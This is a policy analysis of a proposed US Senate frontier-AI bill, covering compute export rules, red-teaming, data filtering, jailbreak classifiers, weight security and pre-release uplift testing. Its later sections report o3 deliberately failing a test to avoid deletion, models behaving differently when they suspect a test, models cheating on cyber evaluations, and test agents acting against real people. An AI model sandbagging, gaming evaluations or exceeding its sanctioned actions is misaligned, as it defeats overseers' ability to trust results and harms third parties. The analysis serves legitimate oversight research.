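The rule is better designed than the bill for cases like Megaspeed. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it covers access through an intermediary and counts data centers together if they share computing resources or workloads. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, but it couldn't easily train one large model on them, and connecting the chips would put the total over the limit. The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a center in Thailand bought its chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company, it needs a license at that point.

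Suppliers must ask whether a data center's customers belong to the restricted group. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign, and that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. This makes it risky for a supplier not to ask. Nvidia's policy was looser. The company told customers it would not sell to those who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to CNBC's reporting in Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*. Under that policy, a center with 10,000 H100s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new limit.

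The rule's weakness is its legal basis. Commerce had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. The department had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it the power to regulate such rentals. The bill's supporters said in a statement from Senator McCormick's office (2025) that Commerce had "no authority to require a license" for cloud access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Caixin's *U.S. House Passes Bill to Curb China's Cloud Access to AI Chips* (2026), but by mid-November the Senate had not. A data center that challenges the rule will probably quote these statements in court. S. 5616 would have avoided the question of Commerce's authority for its own customer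 checks by putting them in a statute.

The November rule also seems to leave out data centers in the United States, because it applies to chips that a company exports or transfers abroad. A company in Shanghai that rents chips in Virginia would then fall outside it. Both the January 2024 proposal and S. 5616 would have required the cloud provider to check that customer. In June 2026, Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House's China committee, introduced the Cloud Security Act to address such rentals. But IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that the bill would allow, but not require, cloud providers to tell Commerce about suspected misuse.

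## Red-teaming, safeguards and security while a model is built

The data center reports and customer checks would help the Office find out who was training very large models. For the training itself, section 5(b)(2) of the U.S. Senate bill would require the Under Secretary to issue "required standards for red-teaming practices and other appropriate techniques", in coordination with NIST, CISA and the Secretary of Energy. Under section 7, CISA would write separate standards to protect model weights. Developers would have to follow both sets of standards and report to the Office on how they were doing so.

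Under section 8, developers "shall implement" the standards, even though the bill's list of the Office's functions calls the first set "guidance".

Some safeguards work only if the developer chooses them before training, so these duties could achieve what a review of the finished model can't. For example, reviewers might decide that a model contains too much information about dangerous viruses for its developer to publish the weights. Nobody has a reliable way to remove that information, so the developer may have to retrain the model on different data. That would cost roughly $100 million for the smallest covered model, much more than leaving the material out in the first place.

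The standards can cover only "development and training", which expressly includes "data curation", so the Office could tell developers what to leave out of their training data. Its authority over safeguards that operate after release is less clear. The Office could require a developer to build and test a filter for customers' requests, but perhaps not to keep the filter running once the model was on sale. A company could then pass the review with an expensive safeguard and weaken it later to save money. Adding "and deployment" to "development and training" would have given the Office clear authority over these safeguards.

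### Removing dangerous material from the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering dangerous biology out of a model's training data keeps the model from learning it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. A keyword search cleared more than 90 percent of the documents. In the strictest version, the researchers deleted all the rest. In a milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents in the data for the last stage of training, and put the harmless ones back. That check used less than 1 percent of the compute needed for training. The share would be smaller for a covered model, because the compute needed to check a document doesn't depend on the size of the model trained on it.

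The filtered models scored low on questions about the dangerous topics and did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of it, or up to 25,000 papers according to the University of Oxford (2025). The models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps, whereas earlier safeguards had consistently been undone within several hundred. This result is the best answer so far to MIRI's point that anyone who has the weights can remove a model's refusals.

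But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. A second defense helped against this, though no defense in the study withstood an attacker who combined fine-tuning with supplied documents. The models were also small. By the formula for training compute, each took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations to train, or about 1/4,400 of the bill's threshold.

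Anthropic got a weaker result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether CBRN material was filtered out of their data. Filtering lowered the score on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so filtering cut the model's margin over guessing by a third (2.9 of 8.7 points). There was no significant loss in other abilities at that setting, but stricter filtering mainly hurt performance in ordinary chemistry and biology. Since even the unfiltered model did only a little better than guessing, the test can't show how well the method would work on a frontier model with far more of this knowledge.

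Some evidence suggests that filtering works better as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a proxy for a dangerous subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, a developer using the filtered data would need about 7,000 times as much compute to match an unfiltered model's performance on medical text. This multiple was lower for smaller models. If that trend continued up to the bill's threshold, filtering would be a very strong safeguard, but 1.8 billion parameters is far below the scale of a covered model.

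The evidence on specialized biology models is less encouraging. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* says it is unclear how well filtering works, particularly against people who fine-tune the model. In October 2026, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was effective and selective but might not withstand fine-tuning. Such models are too small for the bill to cover.

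Filtering also forces a developer to give every customer the same level of knowledge, although a vaccine laboratory may need information that a stranger shouldn't have. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes an alternative developed with AE Studio. During training, a model stores what it learns about each sensitive subject in a separate module, which the developer can later delete or leave in for trusted users. With four subjects, a single training run gives 16 versions of the model. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will. The method would have suited the April 2024 framework, which had license tiers, better than it suits the bill, which dropped them.

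The Office could have justified a filtering standard for developers that plan to publish their weights, because those developers have few other lasting safeguards. The case is weaker for models that stay on a company's own machines, because the company can also control how people use them.

### Refusals, classifiers and how long they hold

A jailbreak is a way around a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests. Some developers add classifiers to stop jailbreaks. These are separate programs that monitor the conversation and block dangerous exchanges.

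Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. According to its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first system reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, but raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and made the model refuse slightly more harmless requests. The second system runs a check that needs little computing power on every exchange and sends only the suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. It adds about 1 percent to computing costs, and in a month of real use it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests, or one in 2,000.

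Anthropic paid outsiders to try to break the first system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a program, run with the security company HackerOne, in which testers tried to get answers to ten CBRN questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it, with a possible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. Anthropic says a bounty program for the first system found one universal jailbreak. Testers have made 198,000 attempts to break the second system over more than 1,700 hours, and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak. These are the company's own counts, but it didn't do all the testing itself. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank UK AISI, CAISI and the research group FAR.AI for attacking versions of the second system.

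UK AISI's independent tests had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had examined by December 2025, when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, a fortyfold improvement but still only about one working day. The institute thought a novice would need far longer, so safeguards like these may stop many of the people who most need a model's help. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

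A rule that safeguards must survive 40 hours of expert attack would be easy to understand, and both models in the British comparison would have failed it. The Office would also need to specify the testers' skill, tools and access to the model, and update all three often, because an hour of an expert's time isn't the same as an hour of a bounty hunter's, and an automated attack makes both less informative. A rule that only required developers to conduct red-teaming would be easier to write, but a developer could satisfy it with inexperienced testers and a short deadline.

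The British data also give a good reason to make the standards compulsory. More capable models were hardly any better defended than weaker ones, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attack. The developer's effort on defenses mattered most, so a compulsory minimum would have the most effect on developers that now make the least effort.

It would also matter for subjects other than biology, where UK AISI often found jailbreaks much more easily. Testing on nuclear subjects may require classified knowledge. The bill's requirement to work with the Secretary of Energy would help with this, since the Energy Department has that knowledge and cleared staff.

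Cyber requests are harder to police because security workers and criminals ask many of the same questions. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a high score may not mean that a model has the skill being tested. Cyber tests are also harder to run safely. UK AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Government testers would need to follow the same containment rules as developers.

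### Protecting the weights

Safeguards on a company's own machines don't work against someone who steals the weights and runs them elsewhere. Section 7 directs CISA to "develop or identify" standards for protecting the weights and "other sensitive information", in coordination with the National Security Agency, NIST and the Under Secretary. Because the section includes "identify", CISA could adopt a standard that someone else had written, which would save a lot of time.

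Such a standard might require a company to limit all outgoing traffic from the machines that hold a model's weights. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, take up 1.6 terabytes. A thief with a connection of one gigabit per second could copy them in about three and a half hours. At a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about 15 days, which gives security staff much longer to notice. The limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, so a standard also has to cover buildings and staff.

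The usual scale for this kind of security comes from a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, and has five levels, each matched to a more capable attacker. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines the top level as security that could plausibly thwart top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. RAND has since extended the scale to the knowledge of how to train models efficiently, which is harder to protect than the weights because it is spread among many people and documents. The bill's phrase "other sensitive information" is broad enough to include this knowledge. RAND thinks most frontier developers may already follow many of the practices that the lower levels require.

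The developers' current security level is uncertain. An outside commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, estimates that they are at about level 3 on RAND's scale, which should disrupt attacks by criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not by a hostile state. Developers tend to describe their security in terms of their own policies instead. For example, Anthropic activated its "Safety Level 3" protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 as a precaution, but that level is on the company's own scale, not RAND's.

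The same commentary describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorized group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. A CISA standard that covered only the theft of weights might not have covered this breach, because reaching a model is different from taking its weights. Strict rules on contractors' access would help prevent both kinds of breach.

CISA would have had to decide which attackers developers must be able to stop. The sponsors worried about hostile states, which suggests level 5. But if developers are at level 3, as estimated, a level 5 standard would have put every frontier developer in breach on its first day and exposed them all to the daily fine. The Secretary of Commerce could have avoided this by using the bill's power to set timelines, perhaps requiring level 4 first and level 5 some years later.

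A draft of the top level now exists. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, more than 50 participants are working on the standard, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and national security leaders. CISA would benefit from their knowledge of how these systems work, but it would also have to check that the companies hadn't written the standard to suit themselves, since the draft's stated aims include keeping developers productive.

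### What a compliance report proves

Under section 8, a developer would report on its "implementation" of the standards, but the bill doesn't expressly require it to include what its testers found. Biden had asked for red-teaming results in his order. The Office could probably have asked for them too, on the ground that without them it could see that a developer had taken the required steps but couldn't judge how well it had carried out the tests.

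The Anthropic filtering study shows why that isn't enough. Chen and colleagues compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best scored 0.96 out of 1 on a measure that rewards catching harmful documents without flagging harmless ones. But when the researchers added it as a second step to the filter for the real training data, the model trained on that data answered hazardous questions slightly better than one trained without any filtering. A developer could have truthfully reported the 0.96 and still misled the Office about how well the filter worked.

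Even so, the government would learn more from the reports than the public now knows. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for an open-weight model. But Stella Biderman, who co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work and that outsiders can't tell how much of it they do.

The reporting procedures for cybersecurity "may also include ways for the Office to verify" what a developer has done, but the clause on red-teaming reports has no such sentence. A developer that refused an inspection of its red-teaming could argue that Congress left it out on purpose. The Under Secretary would have another opportunity to check when the developer applied to release the model, because that review must confirm compliance with the whole act, but a company that kept its model in-house would not go through the review.

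Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is already a crime, but someone has to discover that a company lied in its report. The bill has no clause on independent auditors and doesn't protect whistleblowers. If a company reported 2,000 hours of expert testing but had done only 200, the engineers who ran the tests would know, and they could lose their jobs for telling the Office. The absence of a whistleblower clause is hard to justify, since it would have been short and cost the government little.

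RAND has outlined several ways to get AI companies to follow security standards. The government could enforce standards for high-risk developers, or authorize developers that meet the standards to sell to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with help from the government. S. 5616 takes the first approach, but it leaves much of the checking to the companies.

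### Published frameworks under California's SB 53

In 2025, California took a different approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law uses the same compute threshold as S. 5616 and places its main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks and protects its model weights.

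| | S. 5616 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sets the standards | The Office and CISA | Each developer |
| Who can read about them | The Office receives the developer's reports | The public, apart from redactions |
| Outside checks | The Office may verify security measures | The developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Whistleblowers | No protection | Protection for employees who work on the most serious risks |

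A template framework from METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, draws partly on SB 53. Under it, a company sorts its risks into tiers, compares its safeguards with the level of risk it has measured, and uses the results to decide whether to proceed with development, release or internal use. The last item goes further than S. 5616.

Many companies already had such policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares those of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists security for model weights as an element they share. Because the policies are published, outsiders can see what a company has promised and notice when it changes those commitments. Some companies go beyond what S. 5616 would have required. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, provides for outside review of the company's risk reports.

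But a company that writes its own standards can also lower them. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company now considers some of its old commitments sensible only if its competitors match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. SB 53 doesn't solve that problem, because it holds each developer to a framework the developer wrote itself. S. 5616 would have set one minimum for every covered developer, so a company that spent heavily on security would at least have known that its American rivals had to do the same.

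## The test before release and the baseline it measures against

Section 5(c) of the U.S. Senate bill requires the Under Secretary to work with the eight partner agencies to design a single test for the common minimum standard. The sponsors call it a "take-home test", which fits because nobody supervises the testing. The Office writes the test and evaluates the results if it opens a review.

### What the test would measure

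The test has to show whether a model can produce outputs that pose CBRN or cyber risks above a "baseline risk", which is what a person could do without a covered model. It must also assess certain features of the model, including its weights and the types of data in its training. The Office could therefore ask whether a developer had filtered dangerous biology out of the training data. It's less obvious how anyone would assess the weights, but that wording might support a requirement to monitor a model's internal activity while it answers questions.

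The Under Secretary must also write standardized rubrics for grading the results. The test measures what a model can do, but the rubrics are for judging whether the model "has incorporated sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs. Measuring both takes two sets of experiments. Testers measure capability by switching off the model's refusals and filters and getting as much out of it as they can, and they measure the safeguards by switching them back on and trying to get around them.

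A model can do well on a test of its safeguards and badly on a test of its underlying capabilities, or the reverse. Suppose a model gives excellent advice on nerve agents with its safeguards off, but skilled testers can't get that advice in 200 hours with the safeguards on. It would be dangerous if stolen but fairly safe as a chatbot. Now suppose a much weaker model has no safeguards and answers every question about nerve agents, but its answers are always useless. A rubric that covered only safeguards would still fail it. The Under Secretary probably couldn't prohibit its release, because a prohibition requires a risk to national security, but the developer would have to explain the failing grade.

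The Office could avoid this by testing in two stages. Developers would first measure capability with the safeguards off, and any model that stayed at or below the baseline would pass. The rest would go on to a test of their safeguards. A model whose weights the developer planned to publish would have to pass at the first stage, since anyone could remove its refusals. The bill allows this design but doesn't require it.

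Within a year of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to send the rubrics to Congress, and the bill doesn't mention a classified version. Companies need to know the general criteria to plan. But a detailed rubric for a biological test would list the steps that a good answer has to get right, so it would be unwise to circulate. A developer that obtained it could also train a model to do badly on those steps while keeping the rest of its knowledge intact.

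### Which person, with which tools

The bill defines baseline risk as a measure of "the ability of a person" to create a CBRN or cyber threat without access to "a covered frontier artificial intelligence model". This baseline excludes the use of any covered model, including those already on sale, but allows the use of models below the compute threshold, since they are not covered.

The effect is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose these are an amateur's chances of completing some step toward a weapon:

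| What the amateur can use | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| The internet | 4% |
| The internet and the best model below the threshold | 8% |
| Those, plus a covered model already on sale | 15% |
| Those, plus the new model under review | 16% |

The bill compares 16 percent with 8 percent, and by that measure the new model doubles the amateur's chances. The main alternative is to measure marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what is already available. This means comparing 16 percent with 15 percent, so the new model adds one percentage point.

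A good reason to prefer the bill's baseline is that it doesn't let a company excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. If a developer had only to show that its model added no more than two percentage points to the existing risk, ten releases in a row could each pass and together raise the amateur's chances from 8 to 28 percent.

But the bill's rule could also lead the Office to prohibit a model even when that would protect almost nobody. This would be most likely in the law's first years, when people would still be using covered models released before the Office existed. A prohibition would be most clearly futile if an equally capable covered model had public weights, because no one can recall them. A better rule would add covered models to the baseline only once their weights are public.

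Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it launched an initiative costing more than $100 million to secure critical software. Skeptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did as well on a range of cyber benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). If they are right, whichever model came out second added little marginal risk. Under the bill, the order of release would make no difference if both models are above the compute threshold.

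The baseline rises as developers learn to train capable models with less compute, because the best model below the threshold improves. If that model raised the amateur's chances to 14 percent instead of 8, the new model at 16 percent would look nearly harmless. It makes sense not to prohibit help that people can already get. But the Office would have no power over the smaller models that had raised the baseline, so the gap in the bill's definition of a covered model would also weaken its test. The bill doesn't specify how often the Under Secretary should update the baseline.

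The bill does not specify who the "person" is. An amateur starts with almost no chance of success, so a small improvement can multiply that chance many times. A trained virologist may gain only a few percent from the same model and still end up much closer to a weapon than the amateur. The Office would probably need separate baselines for amateurs and specialists, and for each of the five risks.

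### One trial, four grades

The best evidence on whether AI helps amateurs in a laboratory comes from a randomized trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had to work out a method without instruction and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

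The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus), compared with five in the internet-only group (6.6 percent).

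So few people succeeded that this comparison settles very little. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. There were some signs that AI helped, as the AI group did better on four of the five tasks and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

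The researchers then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that AI helped at all. This analysis uses more of the data than the main comparison, but it deserves less weight because they hadn't planned it before the trial.

An Office rubric could pass or fail these pooled results depending on who has to prove what:

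| Rule in the rubric | Burden of proof | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fail the model only if the whole interval is above 1 | The government must show that AI helps | Pass, because the interval starts at 0.74 |
| Fail the model if the best estimate is above 1.5 | Neither side | Pass, because the estimate is 1.42 |
| Fail the model if AI probably helps | Mostly the developer | Fail, because the probability is 85.5% |
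| Pass the model only if the whole interval is below 2 | The developer must show that AI doesn't double success | Fail, because the interval reaches 2.62 |

Any of these rules is defensible, and the bill contains conflicting evidence about which one Congress would want. The sponsors' "presumption of approval" favors the first rule, and so does the requirement that the Under Secretary find a risk before prohibiting a release. But the reviewers must also determine whether the developer "has sufficiently mitigated" the risks, which seems to put some burden of proof on the developer. The official who wrote the rubrics would end up choosing the rule.

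The first rule is seriously flawed because it rewards weak studies. Hong and colleagues planned their trial on the assumption that about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would succeed. At the much lower success rate they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a model that doubled the odds of success. A developer with such a model could therefore run an honest trial and pass about 64 percent of the time. By a standard formula, raising the chance of detection to 80 percent would take about 300 people in each group, roughly four times as many as took part. If the Office put the burden of proof on the government, it would at least have to set a minimum study size.

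The trial's control group had no AI, whereas the bill's baseline includes models below the threshold. The AI group could use OpenAI's GPT-4-series models, which were probably below the threshold by Epoch's estimates, so under the bill the control group would have had them too. A trial for the Office would give everyone the best models below the threshold and let half the participants also use the new one. The difference between the groups would probably be smaller still, and the trial would need even more people to detect it.

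Results also depend heavily on the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. These results would fail all four rules in the table.

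The two studies are compatible, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from being able to do it. But an Office that used only computer tests would fail far more models than one that used only laboratory trials. Computer tests are cheap and quick, so it would make sense to start with them and run laboratory trials only on models that do worryingly well.

### A test that one developer ran on itself

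Amazon's study of an unreleased model, run with outside weapons specialists, shows what a take-home test could look like. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. The 527 participants were not experts. In chemistry, for example, each had passed at least one college course but hadn't finished a degree in the subject.

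Participants wrote hypothetical attack plans. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, they played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. In the nuclear scenario, they had $75,000 and planned to smuggle material. Some had the model from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it, then used it to revise the plan the next day. A panel of 67 experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

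Amazon had set its main rule in advance. The model would fail in a subject if it improved any measure of the plans by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of that measure's scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised plans. The model failed only on radiological weapons. Amazon retrained it, updated its content filters and ran the test again, and the model passed.

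This is roughly what the sponsors wanted a developer to do before notifying the Office. The study also shows why the Office should write the rules. Experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better for 19 percent of the biological plans and 69 percent of the chemical plans, with the other two subjects in between. The model would have failed in all four subjects under a rubric that measured only whether it could teach like an expert.

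Requiring an increase of a tenth of the scale is very lenient for unlikely catastrophes. If the model raised the experts' estimate of the chance of mass casualties from 1 to 10 percent, the nine-point increase would be too small to count, even though the chance had grown tenfold. In the biological scenario, the lowest average estimate for plans made with the model was 2.6 percent, so that measure could not have risen by ten points. The model could still have failed on other measures. Amazon chose this rule for its own product, which it couldn't have done under the bill.

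### Cyber ranges

It's easier to measure what a model can do in a cyberattack, because the model can carry out the attack itself. Testers build a cyber range, a simulated computer network, and count the steps the model completes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, uses a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first exploration to complete takeover. The institute estimates that human experts would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

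A model that succeeded in three of ten attempts would fail even the most lenient of the four rules, if amateurs working alone almost never succeed. The institute didn't test any amateurs, but it would be surprising if they succeeded. With only ten attempts, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent, but that range is well above zero. The Office would still have to run the best models below the threshold on the same network before it could set the bill's baseline.

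A regulator would then have to decide how much the result matters. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. The testers had also given it access to the network and told it to attack. The AI Security Institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, but concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself. A regulator could reasonably decide either way on whether that ability is a national security risk.

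The results were out of date by the following month. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to prove it had improved on that range, but it also became the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's original score on The Last Ones. The institute points out that a large jump in ability doesn't always come with a new release.

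S. 5616 requires a test only before release. A developer could test one version, submit the results and have a noticeably stronger version ready before the Office finished reading them. The bill should have required a new test whenever a later version did substantially better on a quick standard measure, such as a cyber range.

### What can go wrong at home

A developer that has spent several hundred million dollars on a model wants it to pass, and could improve its chances without lying. For example, it could give participants an hour of training in how to use the model instead of a week. Even the participants in the academic studies didn't get the most from AI. In Zhang's study, the models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, and in the laboratory trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. On a cyber range, a developer could limit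 how much text the model may process in each attempt. Mythos Preview was still improving at the institute's limit of 100 million tokens, so a lower limit would have made it look weaker.

A developer could also repeat the test. The bill calls for "the results of the evaluation" but doesn't expressly require a developer to report earlier attempts. If a model that doubles the odds of success has a 64 percent chance of passing each trial, a developer that ran three trials would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one pass. Medical researchers address this by registering a trial and its main outcome before the trial begins, as Hong and colleagues did. The Office could have required registration in its regulations, but the requirement should have been in the bill.

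A model's test results may not show its real abilities. Models can often tell when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, reports that the British institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. It also describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test along with a hidden note that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test. The bill would create a similar incentive, because a model that did too well on a chemical weapons test might never be released to the public. Nobody knows whether a model would act on that incentive without a planted note.

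Safeguards could also look stronger than they are if a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39 percent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since the more obvious tests may also have been easier. *SayDo* found no consistent effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the correct response might be to refuse, but it carried out the instruction anyway.

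The Office couldn't solve this by failing every model that was too good at spotting tests, because the measurements aren't reliable enough. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found in *EvalDetectBench* that changing the ordinary conversations compared with the tests could change which model appeared most aware. A prompt that worked well for measuring one model's awareness could do little better than chance on another. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, warned that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify the kind of awareness measured.

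Examining a model's internal activity may work better. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models, and for every model the classifiers distinguished test prompts from ordinary prompts well above chance. The bill's reference to assessing weights might let the Office require this kind of check. But a model may detect a test without changing its behavior, so reviewers could use the check only to decide when to be suspicious of a good result.

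The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it might be in a test. A company evaluating its own product would be much less likely to decline, since it can't release the model without submitting results. It might add a warning instead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish the model is reliable in other settings. The caveat is honest, but a rubric would need a rule for how much to deduct for it.

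Developers can't be given some of the most important test questions, because judging answers about nuclear weapons may take classified knowledge. The baseline may be classified too, because it depends on what the government knows about the obstacles that stop would-be attackers. The Department of Energy could run this part of the test, but the bill tells the developer to "conduct" the evaluation. The Under Secretary could instead ask for access to the model, using the power to demand "additional materials" during a review, though a developer might object that the term doesn't cover access.

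### Why let developers run it

The sponsors had practical reasons for having developers run the test themselves. Amazon invited more than 7,000 people to get 527 participants for its study, and it hired specialists in four types of weapon. If the Office had to run a study of that size for ten models a year, it would need more than 5,000 participants, on a budget that might not cover its staff. Developers can better afford the expense, since a $5 million study would add 5 percent to the roughly $100 million it costs to train the smallest covered model.

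Developers can also start earlier, testing an unfinished model and fixing any problems before they notify the Office, as Amazon did with its radiological results. A government tester who first saw the model at the end would have to send it back and wait. This difference matters more for laboratory trials because they are slow. The one described above took eight weeks in the laboratory, and its results came out six months later. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models before the trial ended.

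Government testers can also use a model on its developer's machines, without the company handing over its weights. Sending copies of the weights to a government office would give spies another place to steal them from. The bill requires the Office to have procedures for protecting proprietary and sensitive information, but not making copies would be safer.

Most of these reasons justify having the developer do the expensive work, but not leaving that work unchecked. The Office could have rerun a random tenth of each test or sent an observer, which would have kept most of the savings and made cheating much riskier.

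### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposes six principles for legislation in the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), published on October 7. NIST would write enforceable safety standards with other agencies, and developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met them. Government and outside experts would also test models continuously.

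| | S. 5616 | Cantwell framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes the standard | The Office, with eight agencies | NIST, with other agencies |
| Who tests the model | The developer | The government and outside experts |
| Check before release | Optional government review | Compulsory independent audit |
| Risks | CBRN and cyber | Also loss of control, self-improvement and agents that escape from tests |
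| If nobody completes the check | The developer may release the model | The model stays unreleased |
| Retesting | None required | Continuous |

The framework divides the testing sensibly. An anonymous committee aide said in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that testing for help with biological or nuclear weapons might need national security expertise. Outside groups might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test. This division would address the need for classified knowledge, and continuous testing would address results that go stale. Outside testers, like developers, would have to deal with models that recognize when they are being tested, but they could refuse to vouch for a model without losing a product launch.

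At least one large developer accepts part of this. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, because no state has the necessary expertise, resources and access. OpenAI has an interest in dealing with one regulator instead of fifty, but its argument about expertise is still good.

The framework's main weakness is that it would stop releases until auditors were ready, which could take years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) made this criticism of another federal proposal in June. It warned that the necessary evaluation methods and certified assessors did not yet exist and would take several years to build. If Congress required audits too soon, it would have to choose between halting new models and accepting audits that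 proved very little. S. 5616 has the opposite problem, since models could be released without review while the Office was getting ready.

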